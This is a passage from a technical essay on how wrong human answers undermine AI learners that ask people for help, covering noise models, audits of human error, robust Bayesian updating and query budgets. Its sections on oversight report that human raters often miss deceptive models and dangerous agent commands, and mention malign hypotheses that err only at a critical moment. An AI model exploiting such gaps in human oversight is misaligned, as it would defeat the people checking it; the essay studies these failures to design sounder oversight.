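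Under Tsybakov noise, the error rate η(x) can be arbitrarily close to one half, but cases that close must be rare. The share of cases with η(x) above ½ − t is at most C times t to the power a, for some positive constants C and a and every positive t. With C = 2 and a = 1, at most 20% of cases can have an error rate above 40%, and at most 2% can have one above 49%. A valuer judging whether houses are worth more than £300,000 might err in this way, being almost always right about a £500,000 house but little better than guessing about one worth £301,000. Wu and colleagues find that under this type of noise the number of mistakes can keep growing with the number of cases, though more slowly than the number of cases, whereas under Massart noise it stays below a constant. The model is wrong if cases don't become rarer as their error rates approach one half, but establishing this takes many judgements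 of borderline cases. Even if the model holds, borderline cases may make up most of a consensus learner's questions, because the model limits only their share of all cases.

A persistent error is one the human would repeat if asked the same question again. In the extreme case, the human always gives the same answer to a given question, so asking again adds no information. A doctor who learned an outdated definition of a disease makes persistent errors. A designer can test for them by asking the same person the same yes/no questions some weeks later. If all errors were independent slips with probability η, the two answers would differ with probability 2η(1 − η), which is 18% when η is 10%. If the answers differ less often than this formula gives for the measured error rate, some of the errors are persistent. In *Consistency is Key* (2023), annotators contradicted their own earlier answers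 around 25% of the time across four language tasks, so much of human variation is not persistent.

Adversarial errors come from someone who wants the learner to fail. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions. With malicious noise, the adversary controls each example independently with probability η, as if one question in twenty, chosen at random, went to a bribed worker. With nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole data set and then chooses which examples to corrupt, up to about the same share, like an insider who can edit the log of answers. Under either version, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate much below η. A low overall rate of wrong answers does not rule out an adversary. A better warning sign is wrong answers that do unusual damage, for instance by falling mostly on the queries that eliminate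 the hypotheses with the most weight.

### Error rates on the cases that learners pick

The most direct test of disagreement as a trigger for asking for help is *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task* (2005). Hachey, Alex and Becker trained two models on different features of the same astronomy texts and ranked 1,000 sentences by how far the models' predictions diverged. Two doctoral students in astrophysics had each marked the names of instruments, celestial objects and spectral features in all the sentences. The students agreed with each other less, and generally took longer per word, on the sentences where the models disagreed most. The relation was weak, with correlations between model disagreement and student agreement of −0.09 to −0.15, depending on the measure. *dopanim* (2024) likewise found that annotators took almost a second longer over animal pictures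 that a model was unsure about than over random ones.

Two recent studies measured accuracy on the picked cases. In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) had nine or ten online workers label each of 3,000 texts from three collections, then let learning algorithms draw on the stored labels. One algorithm picked texts at random, and another picked the texts its model was most uncertain about. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people recruited online to check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Several people checked each sentence, and the majority decided. An AI system also produced up to 50 verdicts on each sentence. Jain and colleagues would leave to people the 280 sentences on which at most 62% of the system's verdicts agreed.

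| Task | Human answers correct on random or all cases | Human answers correct on picked cases |
|---|---|---|
| News topics (Totakura and colleagues) | 71% | 66% |
| Consumer complaints (Totakura and colleagues) | 72% | 67% |
| Film genres (Totakura and colleagues) | 57% | 50% |
| Factual accuracy (Jain and colleagues) | 80.6% | 71.3% |

In the fact-checking study, the majority was wrong on 19% of all sentences and 29% of the queried ones. On the sentences the AI system would not have asked about, the human error rate works out to about 18%. Asking was still worthwhile, because the system was right on only 60.5% of the queried sentences.

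The differences in the crowd study are smaller and come from three runs with a lot of variation, but they are all in the same direction. They also depend on how the learner chooses texts, as the workers' accuracy showed no consistent drop with two other algorithms that chose varied or representative texts instead of uncertain ones.

Totakura and colleagues also counted the texts that every worker got wrong: 89 news items, 36 complaints and 16 film plots. These counts are hard to reconcile with the milder error models. If the ten workers erred independently and their average error rate was below one half on every news item, the probability that all ten missed a given item would be below 1 in 1,024, and we would expect fewer than three such items among 3,000. So either some items mislead most people or people's errors are connected in some other way.

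A third possibility is that the answer key is wrong. One of the 89 news items reports that currency traders had become more pessimistic about the dollar. Its official topic is "World", but nine workers chose "Business" and one chose "Sports". Many readers would agree with the nine. A designer has to decide what the categories mean before counting such answers as errors.

Hard cases could harm a learner because people answer them wrongly more often, or because each wrong answer near a boundary does more damage. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, separated these effects in simulations on three data sets, with error rates of up to 30%. On breast tumour data, errors concentrated on difficult cases reduced the advantage of active learning more than evenly spread errors did at six of the eight rates tested. On the other two data sets they did not. When Uy matched the average share of wrong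 labels the learner received, there was no reliable sign that their location did extra harm. This suggests that a designer should start by measuring how many wrong answers the learner receives. However, Uy's learner was a logistic regression, which fits all the labels together, and a learner that deletes a hypothesis after one answer is much easier to damage.

### People judging AI work

Much of the work that AI developers want people to oversee is difficult even when a learner hasn't selected the questions. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. The most common answer in groups of three people was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model working alone. The raters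 were online workers, not specialists, and Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so these figures are not typical of oversight in general.

Where the model was right, the groups were right about 76% of the time, but where it was wrong, they were right only 36.7% of the time. Some questions had more than two possible answers, so 36.7% is not necessarily worse than chance. Still, people tended to fail on the same questions as the model, which is where a correction would have helped. These raters worked without AI suggestions, and in another part of the study such suggestions lowered the figure further. Accuracy also varied widely by task, with the groups right 89.7% of the time on detailed plans for unsafe actions.

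Coding agents provide evidence from everyday use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic put the share of requests that users accept at 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and later at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high rate alone doesn't show that users are making mistakes. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent submits, so they evidently don't approve everything automatically.

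To find out how much attention people pay when they approve requests, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The share who refused was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the results in support of making the automated check the default. Even so, real users could do much better than the testers' 86% miss rate and still be unreliable.

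This experiment shows why a single error rate can mislead even when it comes from the right set of questions. Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous. Someone who approves everything answers 99.9% of requests correctly but gets every dangerous one wrong. The testers' error rate on dangerous commands was far above one half, so their answers do not fit the Massart noise model. Their error rate also rose with the number of earlier requests, so a rate measured in short sessions would underestimate errors in long ones.

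Approvals from such people carry very little information. Even if the testers had approved every safe command, an approval would multiply the odds that a command is dangerous by 0.864, which would lower odds of 1 to 999 to about 1 to 1,156.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a case in which a driverless car asked a question and received a wrong answer. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi came upon a school bus in Austin, Texas, that was picking up students with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop, as Texas law requires.

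The car then sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody crashed. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

Waymo had already recalled its cars for a software update in December, after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes of school buses since the school year began (The Star, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, 2026). The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the January incident, and its account leaves out what the worker could see. The bus itself was not a borderline case, since the weather was clear and the signals were on.

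The car had acted correctly before it asked, and the human's answer led it to do something illegal. If the car had been a consensus learner that assumed answers were correct, the "No" would also have permanently eliminated every hypothesis that recognized the bus. One incident isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows that a designer can't treat the human's answer as a safe fallback.

These systems differ from learners that ask when their formal hypotheses disagree. Claude Code's permission requests depend on the type of action, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car compared hypotheses. The fact-checker of Jain and colleagues comes closer, because it uses disagreement among repeated verdicts from one model. A designer can treat the size of these effects as a warning, but needs data from the actual system, its questions and the people who answer them.

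### Auditing a sample of queried cases

Researchers can get those figures by checking some of the answers against a slower, better judgement. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues did this in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) for crowd workers who had judged whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. A specialist judged 120 of 1,200 comments again without seeing the workers' labels, and agreed with the workers' majority on 88.3%. Where the workers had been unanimous, the specialist agreed with them on 96.3%. Agreement among the workers ranged from 56–69% on contested topics to over 90% on clear ones.

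That audit sampled a general test set. For a consensus learner, the sample has to come from the queries.

1. Log every query with the answer, the person who gave it, the time, and how many questions that person had already answered in the session.
2. Draw a random sample from the whole log. Complaints and known accidents are worth investigating, but they are not a random sample and would distort the rate.
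3. Have a better judge decide each sampled case without seeing the first answer. This could be a panel of specialists with plenty of time or, better still, a later fact such as a biopsy result.
4. Count the errors, first overall and then by kind of case, by correct answer and by position in the session.
5. Put some of the same questions to the original people again after a few weeks, to separate slips from persistent errors.

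Suppose the audit covers 300 answers and finds 12 errors, a rate of 4%. The Wilson interval is a standard method for a small proportion. With n answers, an observed rate p and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its centre is (p + z²/2n)/(1 + z²/n), and its margin on either side is z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)/(1 + z²/n). Here the centre is 4.6% and the margin is 2.3 percentage points. The interval therefore runs from 2.3% to 6.9%, and a cautious designer would plan for the upper end.

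In the running example with ten hypotheses, the enumeration algorithm keeps the true one only if every answer is right. If errors are independent and the learner makes all nine queries, the probability of this is 0.96⁹, or 69%, at an error rate of 4%, and 53% at 6.9%. The audit can also help set an error budget. Over nine questions, a budget of one wrong answer would be enough with probability 95% at the lower rate but only 88% at the higher one. A budget of two would be enough with probability 98% even at the higher rate. A learner that allows for errors will ask more than nine questions, so its designer has to redo this calculation for the larger number.

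The interval estimates the average error rate over queried cases and doesn't cap the rate for each case. Suppose that 50 of the 300 scans were faint and that 10 of the 12 errors fell on them. The error rate for faint scans is then 20%, with an interval from 11% to 33%. To assume Massart noise, a designer would need a cap of at least 33%, and would still be assuming that no smaller group of scans has a higher rate. If a dangerous kind of case is too rare to appear in a random sample, the designer can audit more cases of that kind or plant known examples, as Anthropic did.

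The auditors can be wrong too. If they err independently on 1% of yes/no cases, 12 disagreements in 300 imply a true error rate of about (0.04 − 0.01)/(1 − 0.02), or 3.1%. Shared errors are more serious because they produce no disagreement. If the specialists learned the same outdated definition as the radiologist, they will count her resulting misreadings as correct. This is the main reason to prefer later facts, when available, to further opinions.

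An audit that finds no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. After 300 correct answers, the 95% upper limit is still about 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 correct answers. The result also goes out of date. As answers eliminate hypotheses, the remaining ones disagree about different cases, which may be harder for people than the early ones. The designer therefore has to keep auditing answers for as long as the learner keeps asking.

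## Updating the hypothesis weights when an answer may be wrong

An audit estimates how many wrong answers a learner will receive. The harm from each one depends on the rule that turns answers into hypothesis weights. Under hard elimination, the rule in the enumeration algorithm, a single wrong answer to a disputed case permanently reduces the true hypothesis's weight to zero.

A gentler rule builds human error into every hypothesis. Suppose each hypothesis specifies the right answer to every case and includes a 5% chance that the human gets it wrong. The learner uses the 5% only to update the weights. It decides whether to ask by comparing the answers that the hypotheses specify as right. If the human answers a disputed case wrongly, that answer had probability 0.05 under the true hypothesis and 0.95 under a rival that specifies it, so the odds shift by a factor of 19 in the rival's favour.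 A right answer to a disputed case shifts them back by the same factor.

Suppose that the true hypothesis and one rival start with equal weight and that the threshold α is 0.01. One wrong answer lowers the true hypothesis's weight to 0.05. It is still plausible, so the learner asks again the next time the two disagree. A second wrong answer raises the odds against it to 361 to 1, which lowers its weight to about 0.003 and removes it from the plausible set.

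A right answer cancels a wrong one, so in effect the learner keeps asking until one hypothesis is two answers ahead. Two wrong answers in a row lead it to pick the rival hypothesis, two right ones lead it to pick the true one, and one of each returns the odds to where they started. If the human errs independently with probability p on disputed cases, the learner picks the rival with probability p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). This is 0.3% when p is 5%, 1.2% when it is 10% and 5.9% when it is 20%. Under hard elimination, the learner decides after one answer, so it picks the rival with probability p.

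### Lock-in and audit queries

Once the true hypothesis has dropped out, only the rival is plausible. With no disagreement left to prompt a question, the learner stops asking and acts on the rival everywhere. Weights change only when an answer arrives, so the true hypothesis stays at 0.003 permanently. This is lock-in, in which a mistake prevents the learner from getting the answers that would have corrected that mistake.

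With more hypotheses, lock-in can be partial. If two rivals remain plausible but disagree about some other kind of case, the learner still asks about those cases. A true hypothesis with a weight of 0.003 can recover if it predicts the new answers better than the rivals. Unless the true hypothesis recovers in this way, the learner cannot correct errors that all its plausible hypotheses share.

A designer can also have the learner make audit queries, which it asks at random with some probability r even when the plausible hypotheses agree. In the example, one right answer to an audit query on a case where the two hypotheses differ lowers the odds against the true hypothesis from 361:1 to 19:1. The true hypothesis is then plausible again, and ordinary queries resume. Under hard elimination, an audit query cannot restore a discarded hypothesis, but its answer can contradict every hypothesis left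 on the list. This gives the designer a warning that the enumeration algorithm otherwise lacks.

The learner makes (1 − r)/r unassisted errors on average, or about 1/r when r is small, before the first audit query on a case that the rival gets wrong. When r is 1%, it makes 99 errors on average and has a 13% chance of making at least 200. The learner makes more errors if the human also answers that query wrongly. It also has to keep asking 10,000 audit questions per million cases.

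That may be acceptable for sorting complaints, but where one error is fatal, an audit query prevents it only with probability r. To prevent it 99% of the time, the learner would have to ask about 99% of cases. Even this assumes that the rival hypothesis errs at ordinary moments. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski points out that a hypothesis with a very low error rate can still err at a very important time. A rival that agrees with the true hypothesis on every case but one passes every audit before that case.

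The designer also cannot keep the learner somewhere safe until it has finished learning. Demski notes that if the hypotheses are all programs up to a certain length, the best available bound on the learning time grows as the busy beaver function of that length, which outgrows every computable function. So the learner might need an answer at any point while it is in use.

### Two theorems about the imitator

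Audits detect lock-in only after errors have begun, so it is better to keep the true hypothesis from dropping out. Two theorems by Cohen and colleagues show how far their imitator achieves this and how many queries it needs to do so.

The theorem about queries bounds the expected sum of θ³ over all steps by |A|α⁻³(24/w + 12), where θ is the probability of a query at each step, |A| is the number of possible actions, and w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The proof bounds the squared disagreement among plausible hypotheses, but only at steps where the imitator observes an answer. The squared disagreement accounts for two factors of θ, and the probability of observing an answer, which is also θ, contributes the third.

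If the sum of cubes is finite, θ tends to zero, but the number of queries may still be infinite. Over T steps, the expected number of queries is at most T^(2/3) times the cube root of the bound on the sum. For ten equally weighted hypotheses, two actions and an α of 0.01, this limit is about 800 × T^(2/3), which is smaller than T only after about 500 million steps. Since α must be below w, the bound on the sum grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and do not know whether a better rate is possible.

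The other theorem, that the true hypothesis stays plausible with probability at least 1 − α/w, holds because the inverse of its weight does not rise on average. Let v be the current weight of the true hypothesis, π(a) the probability it gives to answer a, and M(a) the average probability that all the hypotheses give to a, weighted by their current weights. After answer a, Bayes' rule makes the new weight vπ(a)/M(a), so the new inverse weight is M(a)/(vπ(a)). If the answers come from the true hypothesis, answer a arrives with probability π(a). To find the average inverse weight, we multiply each possible value by π(a), which cancels the π(a) in the denominator, and sum the resulting M(a)/v over all answers. The M(a) sum to one, so the average is 1/v, the inverse weight before the question.

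In the example with equal weights and an assumed 5% error rate, the inverse weight of the true hypothesis starts at 2. A right answer takes it to 1.053 and a wrong one to 20. If the human is wrong 5% of the time, the average is 0.95 × 1.053 + 0.05 × 20, which is 2 again. If the human is wrong 10% of the time, it is 0.90 × 1.053 + 0.10 × 20, or 2.95. The average rises because the answers no longer occur in the proportions the true hypothesis predicts.

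### When some of the answers come from elsewhere

Suppose a fraction g of the recorded answers come from a source the true hypothesis does not describe, such as a slip of the hand, a fault in the log or an intruder. Suppose also that the true hypothesis gives each of these foreign answers a probability of at least 1/C. The effect of one question on the inverse weight then has two parts.

1. For the share 1 − g of answers from the proper source, the cancellation works as before. They contribute (1 − g)/v to the average.
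2. After a foreign answer, the inverse weight is M(a)/(vπ(a)). This is at most C/v, because M(a) cannot exceed 1 and π(a) is at least 1/C. Foreign answers therefore contribute at most gC/v.

These add up to (1 + g(C − 1))/v, so each query multiplies the expected inverse weight by at most 1 + g(C − 1). After Q queries, the probability that the true hypothesis has dropped out is at most (α/w)(1 + g(C − 1))^Q.

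If g is 0.01 and C is 100, each query multiplies the bound by 1.99, so ten queries multiply it by about 970. If α/w was 0.001, the bound rises from 0.1% to about 97%. One more query takes it above 100%, which makes it useless as a guarantee.

C is large when hypotheses are confident, and no finite C exists for a hypothesis that gives some answer probability zero. In the toy problem of Cohen and colleagues, one of the travel agent's clients might insist on a Michelin star every time, so the true hypothesis gives the star probability 1. If the log once wrongly records a recommendation without a star, the true hypothesis's weight falls to zero. The other hypotheses give the star probability one third or two thirds, so the imitator settles on two thirds. It then leaves out the star on one night in three without asking for help, and the client quits the first time this happens.

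The formula gives an upper bound, and the true risk can be far lower. Each query contributes the full factor only if foreign answers are always the ones the true hypothesis considers least likely, and nearly all the remaining weight is on hypotheses that were certain of those answers. For example, suppose two equally weighted hypotheses allow for 1% error, the human errs at that rate, a further 1% of answers are foreign and wrong, and α is 0.005. The true hypothesis drops out in about one in 2,400 runs, but the bound is already 4% after two queries. When the bound becomes too large to be useful, the proof no longer covers the learner, but the learner will not necessarily fail.

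A designer might compensate by lowering α. Offsetting the factor of 970 requires making α 970 times smaller, which makes the bound on the cubed query probabilities about 900 million times larger. A learner that asks more also receives more wrong answers, so α must be lowered again. The two theorems do not give a value of α at which this process stops, because the failure bound grows exponentially with the number of queries.

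Less formal estimates of the number of queries are lower but still large. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy sketched an elimination rule for a human whose answers are not random. The main term in its query count is the total weight of malign hypotheses divided by the lowest prior weight that the learner keeps. Christiano expected the square of that ratio for a human who answers partly at random. Lowering the cut-off by a factor of 970 would then multiply the main term by 970 in Kosoy's estimate and by about 940,000 in Christiano's.

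Lowering α adds few questions when there are few hypotheses and each answer separates them sharply. In the example with two hypotheses and an allowance of 5%, reducing α from 0.01 to 0.001 means that one hypothesis must lead by three answers instead of two. If the human errs 10% of the time, the average number of questions rises from 2.4 to 3.7, and the risk of losing the true hypothesis falls from 1.2% to 0.14%. Lowering α adds many more questions when there is a long list of hypotheses that disagree with the rest one at a time.

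The bound can also be useful if the designer limits the number of queries. With g at 0.1%, C at 20 and at most 100 queries, the multiplier is only 6.6. Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a run of consecutive queries to raise the weight of the true hypothesis. These queries must count toward the limit, since foreign answers can arrive during that run too.

### Putting the errors inside the hypotheses

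The most direct repair is to make the hypotheses describe the answers the human actually gives, including the mistakes. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, call this the most sensible approach when it is easy to model how the data were corrupted. The true hypothesis, combined with the right error process, then generates every answer, so g is zero and the bound of α/w holds for any number of queries.

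The assumed error rate does not have to be exact, but it should not be too low. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) analyses a learner that picks the question on which the weights split most evenly and updates with an assumed error rate. If the assumed rate is at least as high as the highest true rate, the odds against the true hypothesis do not rise on average. A lower assumed rate makes the update "overly aggressive". In the running comparison, where the inverse weight starts at 2, assuming 10% when the truth is 5% lowers the average inverse weight to 1.56 after one question, while assuming 5% when the truth is 10% raises it to 2.95.

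A more cautious learner asks more questions. The table shows the case of two equally weighted hypotheses, with α at 0.01 and a human who independently gets 10% of disputed cases wrong.

| Assumed error rate | Shift in the odds per answer | Lead that decides | Average number of questions | Chance of losing the true hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 to 1 | 2 answers | 2.4 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 3 answers | 3.7 | 0.14% |
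| 20% | 4 to 1 | 4 answers | 5.0 | 0.015% |
| 30% | 2.3 to 1 | 6 answers | 7.5 | 0.0002% |

Doubling the assumed error rate from 10% to 20% adds about one question here and makes the true hypothesis roughly nine times less likely to be discarded. If an audit gives a wide interval for the error rate, the designer should therefore use the upper end. These figures assume that the human's errors are independent. If the human would repeat a mistake every time the question comes up, requiring a longer lead doesn't protect the true hypothesis.

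A designer who cannot settle on one error rate can include several versions of each hypothesis, with rates such as 2%, 10% and 30%. The best-fitting version of the true hypothesis then starts with a third of the hypothesis's original prior weight, which triples α/w. Adding versions in which the human is usually wrong is more dangerous, because it brings back the two worlds with the same answers, which the learner cannot tell apart however much data it gets.

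An average error rate is not enough if errors cluster. The audited radiologist was wrong on 4% of queried scans but on 20% of the faint ones. If the learner assumes 4% everywhere and a rival differs from the true hypothesis only on faint scans, the chance of losing the true hypothesis is 5.9%, compared with 0.17% if the radiologist had been wrong on only 4% of faint scans. When people are usually wrong, requiring a longer lead makes the learner more likely to lose the true hypothesis. Anthropic's testers let through 86% of the planted dangerous commands. If a learner asked such people about such commands and assumed independent errors at any rate up to 5%, it would lose the true hypothesis in at least 86% of runs, and in about 97% if it required a lead of two answers.

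The designer also has to change how the learner acts. Suppose one hypothesis gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and the other gives it 0.05. The imitator's minimum probability for each answer is then 0.05, so it would act without asking in one disputed case in ten, and half of those actions would be wrong. A learner looking for the right answer should use the error rate only to update the weights, and should decide whether to ask by comparing the answers that the hypotheses specify as right.

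### Capping the effect of one answer

Sometimes a designer cannot describe the errors but can put an upper bound on how common they are. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) addresses this case in statistical testing. For each observation, a standard sequential test divides the probability under a rival hypothesis by the probability under the tested hypothesis, then multiplies these likelihood ratios together. One ratio close to zero or infinity can dominate the product, just as one wrong answer can sharply lower the weight of a true hypothesis that makes confident predictions.

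Their test first caps each ratio to lie between c′ and c″. It then divides the capped ratio by the sum of its average under the tested hypothesis and (c″ − c′)ε, where ε is the most that contamination can change the probability of any set of answers. The added term covers the largest increase in the average that such contamination could cause. If the tested hypothesis is true, the corrected ratio therefore averages at most 1, even when an adversary chooses the contamination after seeing all the earlier answers.

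A product of such ratios starts at 1 and does not rise on average, so by Ville's inequality it has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. The imitator's protection of the true hypothesis rests on the same kind of argument. A consensus learner can use this result by testing each hypothesis against each rival and dropping it only when the product reaches 1/δ. The argument works one answer at a time, so it still applies when the questions change, provided the learner recalculates the limits for each question. With N hypotheses, the probability of dropping the true one is at most (N − 1)δ however many questions the learner asks, whereas the other bound grows by 1 + g(C − 1) per query.

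Suppose the true hypothesis assigns probability 0.001 to a wrong answer, a rival assigns it 0.999, and ε is 1%. Without a cap, that answer counts 999 to 1 against the true hypothesis. With the cap and correction, it counts about 90 to 1. If δ is 0.01, the learner drops a hypothesis when the odds against it reach 100 to 1, so the true hypothesis survives a single wrong answer. Right answers also count for less, so the learner needs two of them instead of one to drop the rival.

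The method needs ε to be less than half the largest difference between the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to any set of answers. If one gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.8, ε must be below 5%. Above that limit, contamination could make either hypothesis look like the other, and a version of the test ignores the answer. Both hypotheses stay plausible and the learner keeps asking, which is a better failure than lock-in. Saha and Ramdas show that when contamination is rare, evidence against a false hypothesis builds up almost as fast as in the uncapped test.

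The limit ε has to hold for every question, not just on average. If people nearly always get one kind of question wrong, the guarantee fails for rival hypotheses that differ from the true one on those questions, even if such questions are rare.

### Tempered updating

Tempered updating weakens the evidence from every answer, not only the extreme ones. It takes the probability that each hypothesis gave the answer, raises it to a power η, called the learning rate, and multiplies the hypothesis's weight by the result. Setting η to 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and setting it to 0 leaves the weights unchanged.

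Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) show why a learning rate below 1 can help in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. They fitted curves to points whose true average was zero everywhere. About half the points had random noise and the rest lay exactly at zero, but every model assumed the same amount of noise throughout. As the sample grew, ordinary updating moved the weight to ever more complicated curves, which predicted badly. In an illustration with 100 points, a learning rate of about 0.4 gave good predictions. So a wrong assumption about noise can distort the weights even when some of the data have less noise than assumed.

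Tempering works under a condition very close to the one the imitator's proof needs. In *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, de Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019) explain the tempering condition, called the central condition. It uses the ratio of the probability that any given hypothesis gave to an answer to the probability that the best hypothesis gave. This ratio, raised to the power η, must average at most 1 over the answers that really arrive. The inverse weight of the best hypothesis is a weighted sum of products of these powers, so under this condition it does not rise on average, and the failure bound of α/w holds again for any number of queries.

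If the true hypothesis describes the answers correctly, the condition holds for every η up to 1. Otherwise there is no general guarantee, though de Heide and colleagues prove that some positive η works for a broad family of regression models that make wrong assumptions about the noise. They assume that cases arrive independently from a fixed distribution. A consensus learner chooses its cases, so for the imitator's argument to work, the condition must hold on every question the learner might ask.

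For yes/no answers, the permitted η depends on the true error rate, p. If the hypotheses assume 5% error, tempering changes the shift of 19 to 1 into 19^η to 1. The condition holds when this shift is no larger than (1 − p)/p. At a true rate of 10%, the limit is 9 to 1, so η can be at most 0.75, which has the same effect as assuming 10% error. At 20%, η can be at most 0.47. If people are wrong half the time or more, no positive η works. Tempering also doesn't help with hard elimination, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero.

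The best η depends on the truth, which the designer doesn't know. *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016) notes that when the model is wrong, η has to stay some distance below 1 even in simple problems. Learning η by ordinary Bayesian updating did not work in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, so they chose it by a separate procedure called SafeBayes. There are now several methods, which *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) compares. In simulations with a misspecified model, *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) found that updating with a learning rate estimated from data predicted new data better than ordinary updating did. None of these methods gives a learner a safe η before its first question, and two wrong answers can be enough to cause lock-in. A designer who has audit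 data on yes/no questions does better to use the measured error rate directly.

### Coarsened updating

Miller and Dunson propose a learning rate that falls as answers accumulate. Their method conditions on the clean data being close to the recorded data, rather than identical to it. This is approximately tempered updating with η = 1/(1 + n/m), where n is the number of answers and m reflects how much corruption the designer expects. The n answers then count as n/(1 + n/m) answers, which never exceeds m. With m at 100, a hundred answers count as 50 and a thousand as about 91.

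In Miller and Dunson's example, a team tests whether an outcome has a probability of exactly one half. The true probability is one half, but faults in the experiment shift the recorded rate to 51%. Ordinary updating eventually rejects the true hypothesis, because with enough data even a shift of one percentage point becomes overwhelming evidence against it. Setting m to 1,250 allows for shifts of about two points, so the coarsened weights continue to favour the true hypothesis. When the recorded rate is 56%, the shift is well beyond that tolerance, and the weights rightly favour the alternative.

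Coarsening protects against a small, steady distortion over a long record, but it does not restore the bound of α/w, because early answers count almost in full. With m at 100, two wrong answers at the start still make the odds about 320 to 1 in the two-hypothesis example, and the true hypothesis drops out. For an example of steady distortion, suppose a demonstrator says yes 80% of the time, but a fault in the log turns half of her noes into yeses, so the log shows 90%. With equal starting weights and α at 0.01, after about 125 answers ordinary updating drops the true hypothesis in favour of a rival that predicts 90%. With m at 100, the odds against the true hypothesis settle at about 39 to 1, so it keeps a weight of about 0.025 and remains plausible.

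The drawback is that the learner never stops asking questions. If the log is accurate and she does say yes 90% of the time, the record looks the same, so the 80% hypothesis, which is now false, keeps its weight of 0.025. The learner takes the lower probability for each answer, 0.8 for yes and 0.1 for no. These add up to 0.9, so it asks her about roughly one such case in ten for as long as it runs.

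## Choosing a query rule whose bounds survive wrong answers

Coarsened weights keep the true hypothesis plausible, but the learner never stops asking questions. A designer who can say how often the human errs can also limit the number of questions by counting strikes. A strike is a disagreement between a hypothesis and one of the human's answers. The enumeration algorithm deletes a hypothesis at its first strike. The rules below allow some strikes, and they differ in how many they allow and what they assume about the human.

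### A fixed budget of wrong answers

Suppose the human gives at most k wrong answers over the whole run. The learner drops a hypothesis once it has disagreed with the human k+1 times, and acts alone only when all the remaining hypotheses agree. The true hypothesis disagrees with the human only when the human is wrong, which happens at most k times, so it is never dropped. Any output on which all the remaining hypotheses agree is therefore right, and the learner makes no unassisted errors. It still acts on the human's wrong answers, of which there are at most k.

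Every query comes from a disagreement, so at least one remaining hypothesis gets a strike whatever the human answers. Each of the N−1 false hypotheses is removed after k+1 strikes, and the true one can get at most k. The learner therefore makes at most (N−1)(k+1) + k queries, which equals N(k+1) − 1. With ten hypotheses, the limit is 29 queries when k = 2, compared with nine when k = 0. The count is lower when cases split the list evenly. If the four cases that settled the error-free example each come up three times and the human answers correctly, the learner needs twelve queries.

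No rule with the same guarantee can have a lower limit. Any hypothesis with k or fewer strikes could be the true one, because all of its strikes could be the human's mistakes. A learner that acts while two such hypotheses disagree may therefore be wrong.

If the (k+1)th wrong answer comes while the learner still has rivals to rule out, it permanently removes the true hypothesis. As in the enumeration algorithm, a list of yes/no hypotheses cannot become empty, so the learner continues with false ones. The strike counts may give the designer some warning. If every hypothesis on the original list has at least s strikes, the human has made at least s mistakes, because one of those hypotheses is true. Once the lowest count reaches k, the human has made at least the k mistakes that the rule can tolerate, and the designer should stop the learner. But a rival that agrees with the mistakes keeps a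 low count, so a low count does not prove that the human has made fewer than k mistakes.

Choosing k is hard because a larger budget leads to more questions and so to more mistakes. In the audit example, the radiologist was wrong on 4% of queried scans, with an interval whose upper end was 6.9%, and a budget of two was ample for nine questions. But that budget allows 29 questions, and over 29 questions it is sufficient with probability 89% at a 4% error rate and only 68% at 6.9%. To be 99% sure that the budget is sufficient at a 4% error rate, the designer needs a budget of eight, which allows up to 89 queries. Each extra unit of budget allows ten more queries, which bring 0.4 more mistakes on average. At a 10% error rate they would bring one more mistake, and by this calculation no budget would be large enough. With N hypotheses, this happens at an error rate of 1/N. A budget therefore suits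 the clerk who looks everything up better than it suits someone who errs at a steady rate.

### Certifying one answer at a time

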